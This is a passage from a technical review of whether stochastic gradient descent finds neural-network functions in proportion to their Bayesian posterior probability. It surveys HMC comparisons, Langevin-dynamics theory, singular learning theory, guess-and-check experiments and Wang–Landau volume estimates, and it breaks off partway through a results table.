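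The quality of the sampling matters a great deal here. Wenzel and colleagues estimated gradients from small batches, which takes less computation but introduces errors, though their diagnostics suggested the errors were small. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more exact method that simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's surface. They computed every gradient from the full training set of 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They drew 720 samples of a modified ResNet-20 on 512 specialized processors, which took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the training set in ordinary training.

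They reached the opposite conclusion. The posterior at T = 1 beat both a single SGD network and an average of 50 of them.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Same answer as HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, averaged | 89.64% | 94.01% (one chain against two others) | 70.91% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |

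The average of 50 networks is the fairest comparison for Claim B because independently trained networks are a sample from the optimizer distribution. Its accuracy was about one percentage point below HMC's, and its predictions agreed with HMC's almost as often as separate HMC runs agreed with each other. For a ten-class problem and a finite network, these results are respectable support for a rough version of the claim. But they only compare averages, and two distributions over functions can have similar averages without matching function by function.

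The agreement weakened when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the images, for example with noise. The SGD average was then about six percentage points more accurate than HMC, and the two gave the same answer only 79.29% of the time, while separate HMC runs agreed 86.00% of the time. So the functions found by SGD and those sampled from the posterior behaved similarly on ordinary test images but quite differently on corrupted ones.

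Izmailov and colleagues also found that the posterior's accuracy changed little when they varied the spread of the prior over weights across a wide range. On film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. The researchers conclude that the architecture matters more than the distribution of the weights in determining a useful prior over functions, as the architecture explanation requires.

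They traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without it, the effect disappeared. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of the three factors in its title, so augmentation can't be the only cause.

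The lack of data augmentation also limits what the HMC result can show about ordinary training. Altered copies of training images aren't independent examples, so they can't easily be handled with Bayes' rule, and Izmailov and colleagues left them out. Their single SGD network reached 83.44% accuracy, while Wenzel and colleagues' version, with augmentation, more training images and some differences in design, reached 92.22%. The comparison with the posterior therefore involves networks that are much less accurate than those SGD can produce with a similar architecture.

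HMC may also have missed part of the posterior. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of its predicted probabilities passed a standard check for agreement between separate runs, but some of the weights clearly failed it. Izmailov and colleagues note that a sampler can always miss regions that hold most of the probability.

Five years later, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still cites their samples as the gold standard and notes that cheaper methods often differ substantially from them. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that researchers should pay more attention to how well samplers explore the neighbourhood of a single solution, not just whether they visit enough different ones. Better local sampling would be useful, but it can't show how often SGD should end up near one solution rather than another.

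Recent work also makes more cautious claims about SGD itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) judges the strong claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior to be likely false for real-world networks. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) offer a local version of the claim and support it with experiments. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles into a posterior with an altered temperature, restricted by which nearby regions it can reach.

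## Whether theory predicts that gradient descent samples by volume

SGD and the Bayesian posterior agreed fairly closely on MNIST, but their definitions don't require this. A general argument connecting the two would give us reason to expect agreement on untested networks and tasks.

### Gradient descent with uniform noise

The most precise argument comes from statistical physics. Suppose we add a small random amount to every weight at each step of gradient descent:

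θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η∇U(θ_(t−1)) + √(2ηT) ξ_t.

As in the MCMC experiments, U is the total training loss plus a penalty for weights that are unlikely under the prior. The noise ξ_t contains an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight, and the temperature T sets its strength. With very small steps, this is Langevin dynamics, which physicists use to describe a particle that rolls downhill while molecules jostle it. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain that after a long enough time the weights follow the distribution that those experiments sampled, known as a Boltzmann distribution:

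p(θ) ∝ e^(−U(θ)/T).

At T = 1, this is the Bayesian posterior over weights.

If a narrow valley has U = 0 and a wide valley has U = 2 and 1,000 times the volume, then at T = 1 the weights are 1,000 × e^(−2), or about 135, times as likely to be in the wide valley. At T = 0.2, the factor is 1,000 × e^(−10), or about 0.05, so the weights are more likely to be in the narrow, deeper valley. If the two valleys were equally deep, the weights would be 1,000 times as likely to be in the wide one at any temperature.

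SGD's noise comes from the random choice of training examples. Smith and Le show that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space, SGD would follow Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. They acknowledge that real SGD noise doesn't meet this condition, but suggest that its effects are similar.

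The argument also depends on the penalty on large weights in U. Once a process reaches equilibrium, the distribution of starting weights no longer matters. If people train without the penalty, as Zhang and colleagues did, nothing in U represents the prior.

### Why SGD doesn't settle into the posterior

Huang and Deng (2026) review research on SGD noise in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The noise varies from place to place and tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. SGD therefore escapes narrow valleys more easily than it would with uniform noise, and may favour wide valleys more than their volume warrants. Even after the training loss levels off, the weights can keep circulating instead of reaching equilibrium. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds that the usual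 derivation also assumes the loss has no flat directions at its minima, but the losses of neural networks do.

SGD noise can also vanish. With squared error and no penalty, a network whose outputs exactly match the training labels has zero gradient on every example, so SGD stops there. Langevin dynamics would keep moving among the solutions and eventually visit them in proportion to their volume.

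When some noise remains, flat directions cause a different problem for the Boltzmann argument. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) analyse SGD with realistic step sizes near a minimum. They find that the spread of the weights levels off in steep directions but keeps growing with the number of steps in nearly flat ones. Their experiments on image and language models showed the same pattern. SGD therefore fails to settle in the directions that give a solution a large volume.

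Reaching equilibrium could also take far too long. With uniform noise, the time to cross a barrier of height ΔU grows roughly as e^(ΔU/T), so a barrier of 50T multiplies that time by about 5 × 10^21. Barriers may be less of a problem than this suggests, since Huang and Deng report that low-loss paths usually connect solutions from separate training runs. But Mingard and colleagues, who used short training runs, warn that the physical analogy may hold only on prohibitively long timescales.

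### Large basins of attraction

A different argument relies on a solution's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. Wu, Zhu and E (2017) conjectured in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* that solutions that generalize well have such large basins that randomly chosen starting weights almost always fall into one of them.

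Ordinary training hardly ever produces bad solutions, so to get some to compare with good ones, the researchers added images with deliberately wrong labels to the training set. In one experiment, they trained a small convolutional network with 3,781 weights on 512 correctly labelled images, drawing mislabelled "attack" images from the rest of the original training set. The resulting networks still classified the 512 images correctly but could do very badly on the test set.

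Wu and colleagues then measured how sharply the loss curved around each solution. The bad solutions were in much narrower valleys, both in the small networks and in a larger one trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In high dimensions, a modest difference in width can make a huge difference in volume. For example, a valley that is 10% narrower in each of 1,000 directions has about 10^(−46) times the volume.

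They also checked whether SGD's noise caused the good generalization. On 10,000 MNIST images, three networks trained with the full gradient got between 96.9% and 97.9% of test images right, and SGD beat this by at most about 1.5 percentage points. So the noise can't be the main reason these networks generalize.

This is good evidence against an explanation based on noise, but weaker evidence for Claim B. Curvature describes the valley around a solution, not its whole basin, and Wu and colleagues call it only a rough estimate. It couldn't distinguish between solutions with similar test accuracy. Training on mislabelled images also produces one particular kind of bad solution, which may not be typical. The more fundamental problem is that a basin of attraction depends on the optimizer, so saying that good solutions have large basins is nearly the same as saying that gradient descent usually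 finds them. This applies to full-gradient training too, because it is still gradient descent.

Mingard and colleagues connect basins with volume by arguing informally that functions with vastly more volume should attract vastly more starting points. This is plausible, and if the initial weights already compute a function that fits the training data, training will often keep that function. But such weights are extremely rare, making up only 10^(−434) of weight space in the earlier example with 10,000 training examples. Practically every training run starts somewhere else, and the volumes alone don't determine where it goes.

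### The analogy with evolution

Mingard and colleagues think evolution may be a better analogy than physics, because it doesn't require equilibrium. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have vastly more sequences than others. A mutating population usually finds a common shape long before a rare one. If the common shape works well enough, it can spread before a better but rarer one appears. Schaper and Louis called this "the arrival of the frequent" in 2014. To a first approximation, the chance of evolution reaching a shape is proportional to the chance of getting it from a random sequence, and the shapes of natural RNA fit this pattern.

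The analogy with evolution suits networks that stop training as soon as they fit the data. However, mutations occur regardless of whether they help, which is why common shapes turn up first. Gradient descent uses the training errors to calculate which way to move, so it could head straight for a rare function. Mingard and colleagues say the analogy needs further exploration.

### A model that samples the posterior exactly

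Claim B is exactly true in at least one case. Vardi notes that in linear regression, gradient descent with squared error ends at the solution nearest to its starting point among those that fit the data. For example, if a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example has input (1, 0) and label 3, gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. Sampling the posterior gives the same result, because the training example fixes w₁ at 3 and leaves the probabilities for w₂ unchanged.

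The same reasoning works for any number of weights if the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero. The data fix some combinations of the weights. The remaining combinations are independent of these, so neither training nor conditioning changes their distribution. Gradient descent from random starts therefore samples the posterior without needing noise or equilibrium. This also applies to a neural network in which only the last layer is trained, since its output is linear in those weights.

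Gradient descent does not, in general, sample by volume when the earlier layers are trained too, which fits the mismatch between the neural tangent kernel and the NNGP posterior on MNIST.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Even for a linear model, gradient descent no longer samples the posterior if the loss function changes. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. That classifier's boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. As they grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to account for nearly all of the remaining loss, and further training turns the boundary away from them.

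Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when its weight vector is less than 90° from the input. Two training inputs of equal length point at 60° and −60°, and both should get a "yes". Any weight vector between −30° and 30° fits them. If random weights favour no direction, the posterior is spread evenly over that range, but gradient descent always converges towards 0°. For a new input at 80°, weight vectors in two thirds of the posterior give a "yes", while the trained classifier always does.

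So Claim B isn't exactly true here, but training strengthens the posterior's bias. The maximum-margin classifier lies well inside the region of weights that fit the training data, so it will often classify an input the same way most of those weights do.

Part of this result extends to ReLU networks that have no residual connections and no thresholds beyond the first layer. Vardi reports that once the loss of such a network is low enough, gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a direction that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. A direction can meet these conditions without being even a local maximum of the margin.

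Like the Boltzmann argument, these theorems describe what happens after unlimited training. For linear classifiers, the distance from the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance at 1,000 steps could therefore require training for a million steps in total. In some simple networks trained to a fixed loss, the size of the starting weights determines which solution training favours. The theorems show that gradient descent itself is biased towards some solutions, but this bias may have little effect if training stops as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly.

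### Rare solutions that algorithms find easily

Results on binary perceptrons, whose weights can only be +1 or −1, are harder to reconcile with Claim B. Baldassi, Zecchina and colleagues have studied these networks since 2015, and *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the work. Most solutions are isolated, so changing a few weights produces errors. Others form dense clusters, and fairly simple learning algorithms find these clusters even though isolated solutions are exponentially more numerous.

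Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10^30 isolated solutions and 10^10 in a dense cluster. Random draws from all the solutions would land in the cluster about once in 10^20. A learning algorithm might land there nearly every time, because the many good settings nearby make the cluster easier to find and harder to leave.

Researchers measure this crowding with *local entropy*. They find the share of weight settings within a given distance of a solution that make no more training errors than the solution does, then divide the logarithm of that share by the number of weights. In shallow networks simple enough to analyse, solutions with higher local entropy tend to generalize better. This suggests that a learning algorithm can find better solutions than a typical draw from the posterior.

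It also shows that solutions in wide valleys don't necessarily take up a large share of the total volume, because narrow valleys can take up more if there are enough of them. Arguments that infer Claim B from SGD's preference for flat minima don't account for this.

The result may not carry over to ordinary networks. Overparameterized networks with continuous weights tend to have large connected regions of solutions instead of isolated points. Pittorino and colleagues also report that cross-entropy loss and ReLUs favour regions of high local entropy, so the optimizer isn't the only reason algorithms end up in them.

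### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how much volume there is near a solution. Classical statistics assumes that the loss rises like a bowl around a single best setting of the weights. In a neural network, the bottom of the bowl may be a line, a surface or something more complicated. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as

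V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. The table compares three losses with two weights, inside a square of side 1 centred on the minimum.

| Loss | Where it is zero | λ | Area with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A point | 1 | 0.000003 |
| w₁² | A line | 1/2 | 0.002 |
| w₁⁴ | A line, with a flatter valley | 1/4 | 0.06 |

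With n training examples, each region of equally good solutions has a posterior probability roughly proportional to n^(−λ). If n is 10,000 and one region's λ is 5 lower than another's, that region is about 10^20 times as probable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected error on new data, measured as log loss above the minimum, as λ/n, so the solutions with the highest posterior probability should also predict best. This result requires, among other things, that the network can represent the true rule.

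This explains how the posterior can favor simple solutions in a network with many weights. But the theorems describe averages over weight space, weighted by how well each setting of the weights fits the data, and SGD doesn't calculate such averages. The approximation also improves as the training set grows for a fixed network, but overparameterized networks have many weights relative to their data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and calls the theory's relation to SGD conjectural.

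*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) takes a step towards connecting the two by studying how Langevin dynamics with a very small learning rate moves among solutions with zero loss. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero along both axes, but the valley along the w₂ axis is flatter. The analysis suggests that weights starting on the w₁ axis drift until they reach the crossing, then stay on the w₂ axis. More generally, weights should move towards solutions with lower λ and end at the lowest λ they can reach through solutions with zero loss.

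That would help explain why noisy training finds solutions with large local volume. But it isn't the same as sampling the posterior, because where training ends depends on which regions are connected to its starting point. Larsson's results also assume uniform noise and a smoothness condition that ReLU networks don't meet, and he hasn't proved that the process converges to the limit he describes.

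Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested their altered version of the posterior by training many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the approximate posterior did, but the two almost matched after they corrected for how easily SGD could reach each region. This is weak support, because they chose the scale of the correction by how well it fitted the SGD results. They also assume that SGD approximately reaches a steady state, which Ignashin and colleagues dispute for nearly flat directions.

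### What would make Claim B true

Claim B would follow from the Boltzmann argument if training had small steps, uniform noise at the right temperature, a penalty that matched the prior, and enough time to explore all the solutions. It also holds exactly for squared error when the output is linear in the trained weights and those weights start from a suitable normal distribution. Ordinary training of a whole network meets neither set of conditions.

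A rough version of the claim needs much less. For any function with some posterior probability, we can write

P_SGD(f|S) = r(f) × P_B(f|S),

where r(f) measures how much more or less often SGD finds f than its volume would suggest. Claim B is roughly true if r(f) varies much less from function to function than the posterior does. Even then, differences in r(f) between the few most likely functions could change the test error, as in the toy example. None of these arguments puts a limit on r(f) for ordinary networks, so its size has to come from experiments.

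## Guess-and-check experiments

Guess-and-check can compare SGD with the posterior of a finite network without the approximations that the NNGP and MCMC introduce. The algorithm is very short:

1. Draw all the weights at random, ignoring the training data.
2. Run the network on the training images.
3. If it gets every image right, keep it. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

A network's training errors don't affect the next draw, so each accepted network is an independent sample from the Bayesian posterior. In regression, outputs are numbers and an exact fit almost never happens, so *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) accepts any network whose training loss is below a small threshold.

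### The cost of guessing

If random weights fit the training set with probability P(S), guess-and-check needs 1/P(S) draws on average. Peleg and Hein's baseline labels each image by a coin flip, so it fits n images in two classes with probability 1/2^n.

| Training images | Average guesses, two classes | Average guesses, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 10^16 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 10^32 |
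| 128 | 3 × 10^38 | 10^128 |

Random networks can need far fewer guesses than this. Adding one image to the training set multiplies P(S) by the probability that a network from the old posterior gets that image right, which on average is the posterior's test accuracy. At 50% accuracy, each new image doubles the number of guesses needed, as in the table. At 83%, each new image adds only about 20%, so going from 16 to 32 images multiplies the number of guesses by roughly 20 instead of 65,536.

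This is why Peleg and Hein could use up to 128 images for one easy pair of digits, 0 and 7. Labeling 128 images by coin flip would take about 3 × 10^38 guesses on average to get every label right, so their success is good evidence that the architecture's prior suits this task. For other tasks they stopped at 32 images or fewer. With very few images, random networks can do worse than coin flips because they tend to give every image the same label, which can't fit a training set with both classes.

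Guess-and-check is infeasible for ordinary training sets. In the earlier example with 10,000 images and P(S) = 10^(−434), finding a single network that fits would take about 10^434 guesses. Pakman and colleagues also rule out guess-and-check for tasks with many classes, where each additional image is harder to classify correctly by chance.

### The case for volume

The idea of testing volume directly grew out of work on solutions that generalize poorly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) searched for these bad solutions around the path that SGD took on a toy two-spiral problem, by rewarding the network for misclassifying extra points. It found them all along the path. SGD evidently passes close to many bad solutions without ending at one, which would make sense if they had little volume.

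In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this by training networks without gradients. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using between 2 and 32 training images. For guess-and-check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

They first confirmed that the same network could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Guess-and-check could in principle have returned one of these bad solutions, but the networks it found generalized much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD, at least when the two had similar losses.

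Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how confident their answers are. In a ReLU network without thresholds, doubling the weights of one layer doubles the outputs. This changes none of the network's answers, but it lowers the loss if they are all correct. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared guess-and-check with SGD within each bin.

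Within a bin, the two methods had similar test accuracy. Networks with lower normalized loss generalized better, even though all of them fitted the training data, and wider networks did better than narrow ones. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone is enough for networks to generalize when there is little data, and that any bias from SGD itself is secondary.

Chiang and colleagues also tried two methods that can handle more images and classes. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random changes to the best weights found so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD without computing a gradient, which is decent evidence that generalization doesn't require gradients. But both methods improve step by step from a starting point, so they have their own basins of attraction and don't sample by volume. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these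 experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

The comparison within bins has a more serious weakness. In slides on the work, Chiang warns that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses. If SGD's useful bias is toward solutions with low normalized loss, then comparing only networks with the same loss removes the effect of that bias.

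The bins do support the narrower claim that, among solutions with a given low loss, the ones that generalize well take up most of the volume. On this view, any method that drives the normalized loss down will find solutions that generalize, and SGD is just a fast one. That would be interesting, but Claim B is about all the weights that fit the data, and most of those have higher losses than SGD's solutions.

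### Starting weights that stop SGD early

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found a problem with how SGD had been initialized. They took 16 MNIST images, eight of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, and used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that classified all 16 correctly. They tested the networks on all 2,008 test images of those digits and averaged the results over every network, without sorting the networks into bins.

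| Method | Starting weights | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard scale | 96.3% |

SGD was barely better than guess-and-check with the weights that Chiang and colleagues had used. But with the standard scale for initial weights, known as Kaiming initialization, guess-and-check made more than four times as many mistakes as SGD.

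Kaiming initialization gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs, which keeps signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. The first fully connected layer of this LeNet has 256 inputs per neuron. Weights between −1 and 1 make its signals about 6.5 times as large as the usual Kaiming formula would, and the other layers enlarge them further. The network therefore starts with very large outputs.

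Large outputs shut down the gradient as soon as the answers are right. For one image, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The strength of the push to increase z further is 1/(1 + e^z). At z = 2 this is about 0.12, so SGD keeps adjusting the weights. At z = 30 it is about 10^(−13), and SGD has practically stopped. The boundary between the classes may still run very close to some of the training images, but nothing moves it away. Peleg and Hein measured the gradients during training and confirmed that this happened.

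With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps improving the fit after it has classified everything correctly, which tends to widen the margin between the boundary and the training images. A short training run can be enough for this. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data with two images per step, or 480 steps for 16 images. The maximum-margin theorems for linear classifiers describe a much slower process, so they may understate how soon this kind of bias can matter.

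The scale of the weights had little effect on guess-and-check, as expected if rescaling a layer hardly changes the network's answers. So the posterior over functions stayed about the same while SGD's accuracy rose by almost 13 percentage points. One posterior can't match both sets of SGD results, and in this experiment it came close only when SGD had nearly stopped working. SGD also did much better than guessing with weights between −0.2 and 0.2, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact Kaiming recipe. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with the digits 3 and 5 and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

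In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD with Kaiming weights was already more accurate than guess-and-check after a single pass through the training data, both on average and within the same loss bin. The two methods had similar normalized losses at that point. This weakens an objection that a defender of Claim B could raise, that Peleg and Hein kept training after the first pass without errors, where Mingard and colleagues normally stopped. The result is a problem for both Claim B and the narrower claim about bins, though it comes from one pair of digits.

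### Starting SGD from a guessed solution

Peleg and Hein then used guess-and-check to find 500 networks that already fitted the 16 images and continued training them with SGD. Nearly all of the networks improved, and their mean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. They ended up much like networks that SGD had trained from ordinary random weights. If SGD were not biased toward some fitting solutions over others, the average accuracy should have stayed roughly the same.

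These networks kept moving, unlike the starting points in the toy example that already fit the data, because cross-entropy loss still has a nonzero gradient when a network makes no training errors. This experiment is the study's clearest demonstration of an optimizer bias, since the starting points were an exact sample from the posterior and SGD moved them to better solutions.

Peleg and Hein infer that the functions that generalize well have only a small volume among those that fit. That depends on what counts as generalizing well. Chance is 50% here, so a typical fitting network, at 83%, distinguishes the two digits much better than chance without any help from SGD. The posterior's gain over chance is about 70% of the gain from properly started SGD, but SGD makes nearly four fifths fewer mistakes. The volume hypothesis therefore does fairly well if generalizing well means 80% accuracy,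 and badly if it means 95%. Pakman and colleagues object to the hypothesis on related grounds, pointing out that generalizing well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

### Why the normalization matters for width

Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves as networks get wider, which would mean that wider architectures have a better prior. Peleg and Hein traced the improvement to how the loss was normalized.

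Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two class scores for an image x. The two studies divide it by different things before computing the loss:

- **Weight normalization (Chiang and colleagues):** divide g(x) by the product of the sizes of all the layers, where the size of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
- **Lipschitz normalization (Peleg and Hein):** divide g(x) by the steepest slope of g, meaning the fastest rate at which the score changes as the image changes. They estimate it by taking the largest slope at any training or test image.

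The steepest slope and an input's score together give a minimum distance to the boundary. If the score is 6 and can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, the boundary must be at least 3 units away. The product of layer sizes gives only a loose upper limit on the slope, and the limit can get looser as the network widens. For example, a layer that stretches r independent directions by a factor of 2 can't stretch any input by more than 2, but its size is 2√r. The size therefore overstates the stretching by a factor of 2 when there are four directions and by a factor of 8 when there are 64.

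Weight normalization can give a wide network a higher loss than a narrow one with the same real margin. The wide network then needs a larger real margin to be in the same loss bin, and networks with larger margins tend to generalize better. A comparison across widths within a bin may therefore be between unusually good wide networks and ordinary narrow ones. When Peleg and Hein used Lipschitz normalization, the trend reversed, and the accuracy of guess-and-check within a fixed bin fell as the network got wider.

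This reversal doesn't show that width harms the prior. Wider guessed networks had slightly larger margins, so a fixed bin could again contain different parts of the two distributions. Peleg and Hein's slope is also an estimate, because the steepest slope might lie between the images they checked. They sensibly base their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all the fitting networks, which needs no normalization.

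### Width and depth

For these averages, Peleg and Hein tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network at several widths. The LeNets for MNIST ranged from 269 weights at the narrowest to 43,746 at the widest, but all could fit the training images. At each training set size they collected 100 fitting networks per method and repeated this with four different sets of images.

Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD. Width made almost no difference with guess-and-check, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that random weights fit the training set also stayed about the same. This agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues' prediction that extra weights hardly change the prior, but it means that the benefit of width must come from SGD.

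When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and still generalized well. Good weights therefore exist in that network, but SGD doesn't find them when it has only a few images. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimizer could. If so, some of the advantage of large networks would be a side effect of how people train them.

Depth had a different effect. Peleg and Hein compared a five-layer LeNet of one third the usual width with versions cut down to as few as two layers. Guess-and-check always did worse with more layers. On the easy digits 0 and 7, SGD could make up for the extra depth and did about as well, but on 3 and 5 and on CIFAR-10 it did worse in much the same way as guess-and-check. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture.

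They also found that random weights were less likely to fit the training set in deeper networks, and took this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. But the probability could also fall because the functions are too simple for the task. As random ReLU networks get deeper, they increasingly give every input the same answer, which can never fit a training set that contains both classes.

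### What small training sets can show

Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks trained with SGD do very well when there is plenty of data, and Peleg and Hein speculate that those trained by guess-and-check would too, if it were feasible to run. Their experiments leave out data augmentation, penalties on large weights and learning rates that change during training, all of which might alter how far SGD departs from the posterior.

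The small training sets probably exaggerate the optimizer's importance, because so many functions fit them. Pakman and colleagues also found gradient training well ahead with 30 images, and this effect of small training sets would explain why its lead generally shrank on larger ones.

Their results on architecture were less consistent with Peleg and Hein's. Random sampling improved with width in most of their comparisons, and depth had mixed effects. They suspect that such differences come from the particular networks and datasets. Their networks' weights were also restricted to two values, so this isn't an exact replication. The evidence that width helps only through SGD is therefore weaker than the evidence that SGD beats random sampling when there are few training images.

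## Estimates of volume for larger training sets

Guess-and-check is usually impractical beyond a few dozen images, and the optimizer may matter more than usual with so little data. To study larger training sets, researchers have used a method from physics that can estimate the volume of networks too rare to find by random sampling.

### The Wang–Landau method

In 2001, Wang and Landau's *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* introduced a way to estimate how many arrangements of a physical system have each possible energy, even when these numbers differ by many orders of magnitude. For neural networks, accuracy can take the place of energy. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with which the network classifies A training images and Q test images correctly.

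If every weight is either +1 or −1, one could in principle find g by checking every combination of weights. But Mele, Menichetti and colleagues calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) that this would take more than 10^13 years for only 100 weights, at one combination per nanosecond. They used the Wang–Landau method instead, though only to count training errors.

The method takes a random walk through weight space and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. Suppose the current weights get all 300 training images right. One step works as follows:

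1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Count how many training and test images the altered network gets right. Say it gets 299 training images right, and the running estimates of ln g are 50 for the current level and 52 for the new one.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), using the running estimates. Here that is e^(50−52), or about 14%. The walk always accepts a move to a level with a lower estimate.
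4. Add a fixed amount, initially 1, to the estimate for the level where the walk now is. If it moved, 52 becomes 53. If it stayed, 50 becomes 51. Also add one to the count of visits to that level.

Levels that the walk visits too often get higher estimates, which makes them harder to enter. Eventually the estimates reach the right proportions, and the walk visits all levels about equally often. For example, if one level has a thousand times as many settings as another, the walk must visit each setting in the larger level a thousand times less often than each setting in the smaller one.

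Once the least visited level has at least 80% of the average number of visits, the algorithm halves the amount it adds, clears the visit counts and continues. It stops when the amount is tiny. It gives only relative volumes, but these are enough to find the test accuracy of a typical network among those that fit the training data. The walk uses the test images, but this doesn't raise the typical network's accuracy, because the method only estimates what random drawing would produce.

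### Small networks that do better than training

In the first studies to compare volume with test accuracy this way, typical networks that fit the training data generalized better than trained ones. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used fully connected networks with roughly 100 to 260 weights to separate two spirals, with only 40 training points. Networks trained with Adam classified 71% to 78% of test points correctly, compared with 83% to 87% for typical networks with the same training loss. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap by one to three percentage points, so short training may explain a little of the gap.

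In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to other tasks, including predicting house prices, recognizing handwritten digits and modelling the language chemists use to describe polymers. They combined the Wang–Landau method with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and calculates the forces on them from the gradient of the loss. This makes the walk more efficient and allows continuous weights.

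On MNIST, Yang and colleagues used a network with 362 weights and 250 training images. Typical networks with low training loss got about 76% of test images right, while networks trained with SGD got about 68%. They call this a "high-entropy advantage", where entropy means the logarithm of volume. In the final version (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), high-entropy networks generally did better than conventionally trained ones across four tasks.

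These results support the volume hypothesis, since the networks that fill most of the low-loss region generalize well. But they count against Claim B, that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. If SGD sampled by volume, it would generalize as well as the typical low-loss network, but in these experiments the optimizer's bias makes it generalize worse.

The advantage also depends on width. When Yang and colleagues widened the network for a spiral regression task to 1,000 neurons, the difference between typical networks and those trained with Adam faded. Networks in practical use are much wider than the ones with the large advantage, so the result for the wider network may be more informative. It is also the most compatible with Claim B.

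### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues applied the method to larger networks whose weights were each either +1 or −1. Their base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and about 76,000 weights. They also tested a deeper version with a second convolutional layer and a wider one with 128 hidden neurons and about 152,000 weights. They trained the networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, using all ten classes.

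To save time, they ran several walks at once, each confined to its own range of test accuracies. The ranges overlapped, and walks in neighbouring ranges sometimes swapped networks. Even so, each estimate for 300 or 600 images took 11 to 27 days.

For comparison, they trained networks with BinaryConnect, which stores a continuous value for each weight but uses only its sign to compute the network's output. They used the Adam optimizer with either the full training set or a small batch at each step. The table gives test accuracies for the base network, with gaps in percentage points. "Random" is the test accuracy at which networks that fit the training set have the most volume.

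| Dataset | Training images | Random | Full-batch training | Full-batch gap | Small-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 27.4 |
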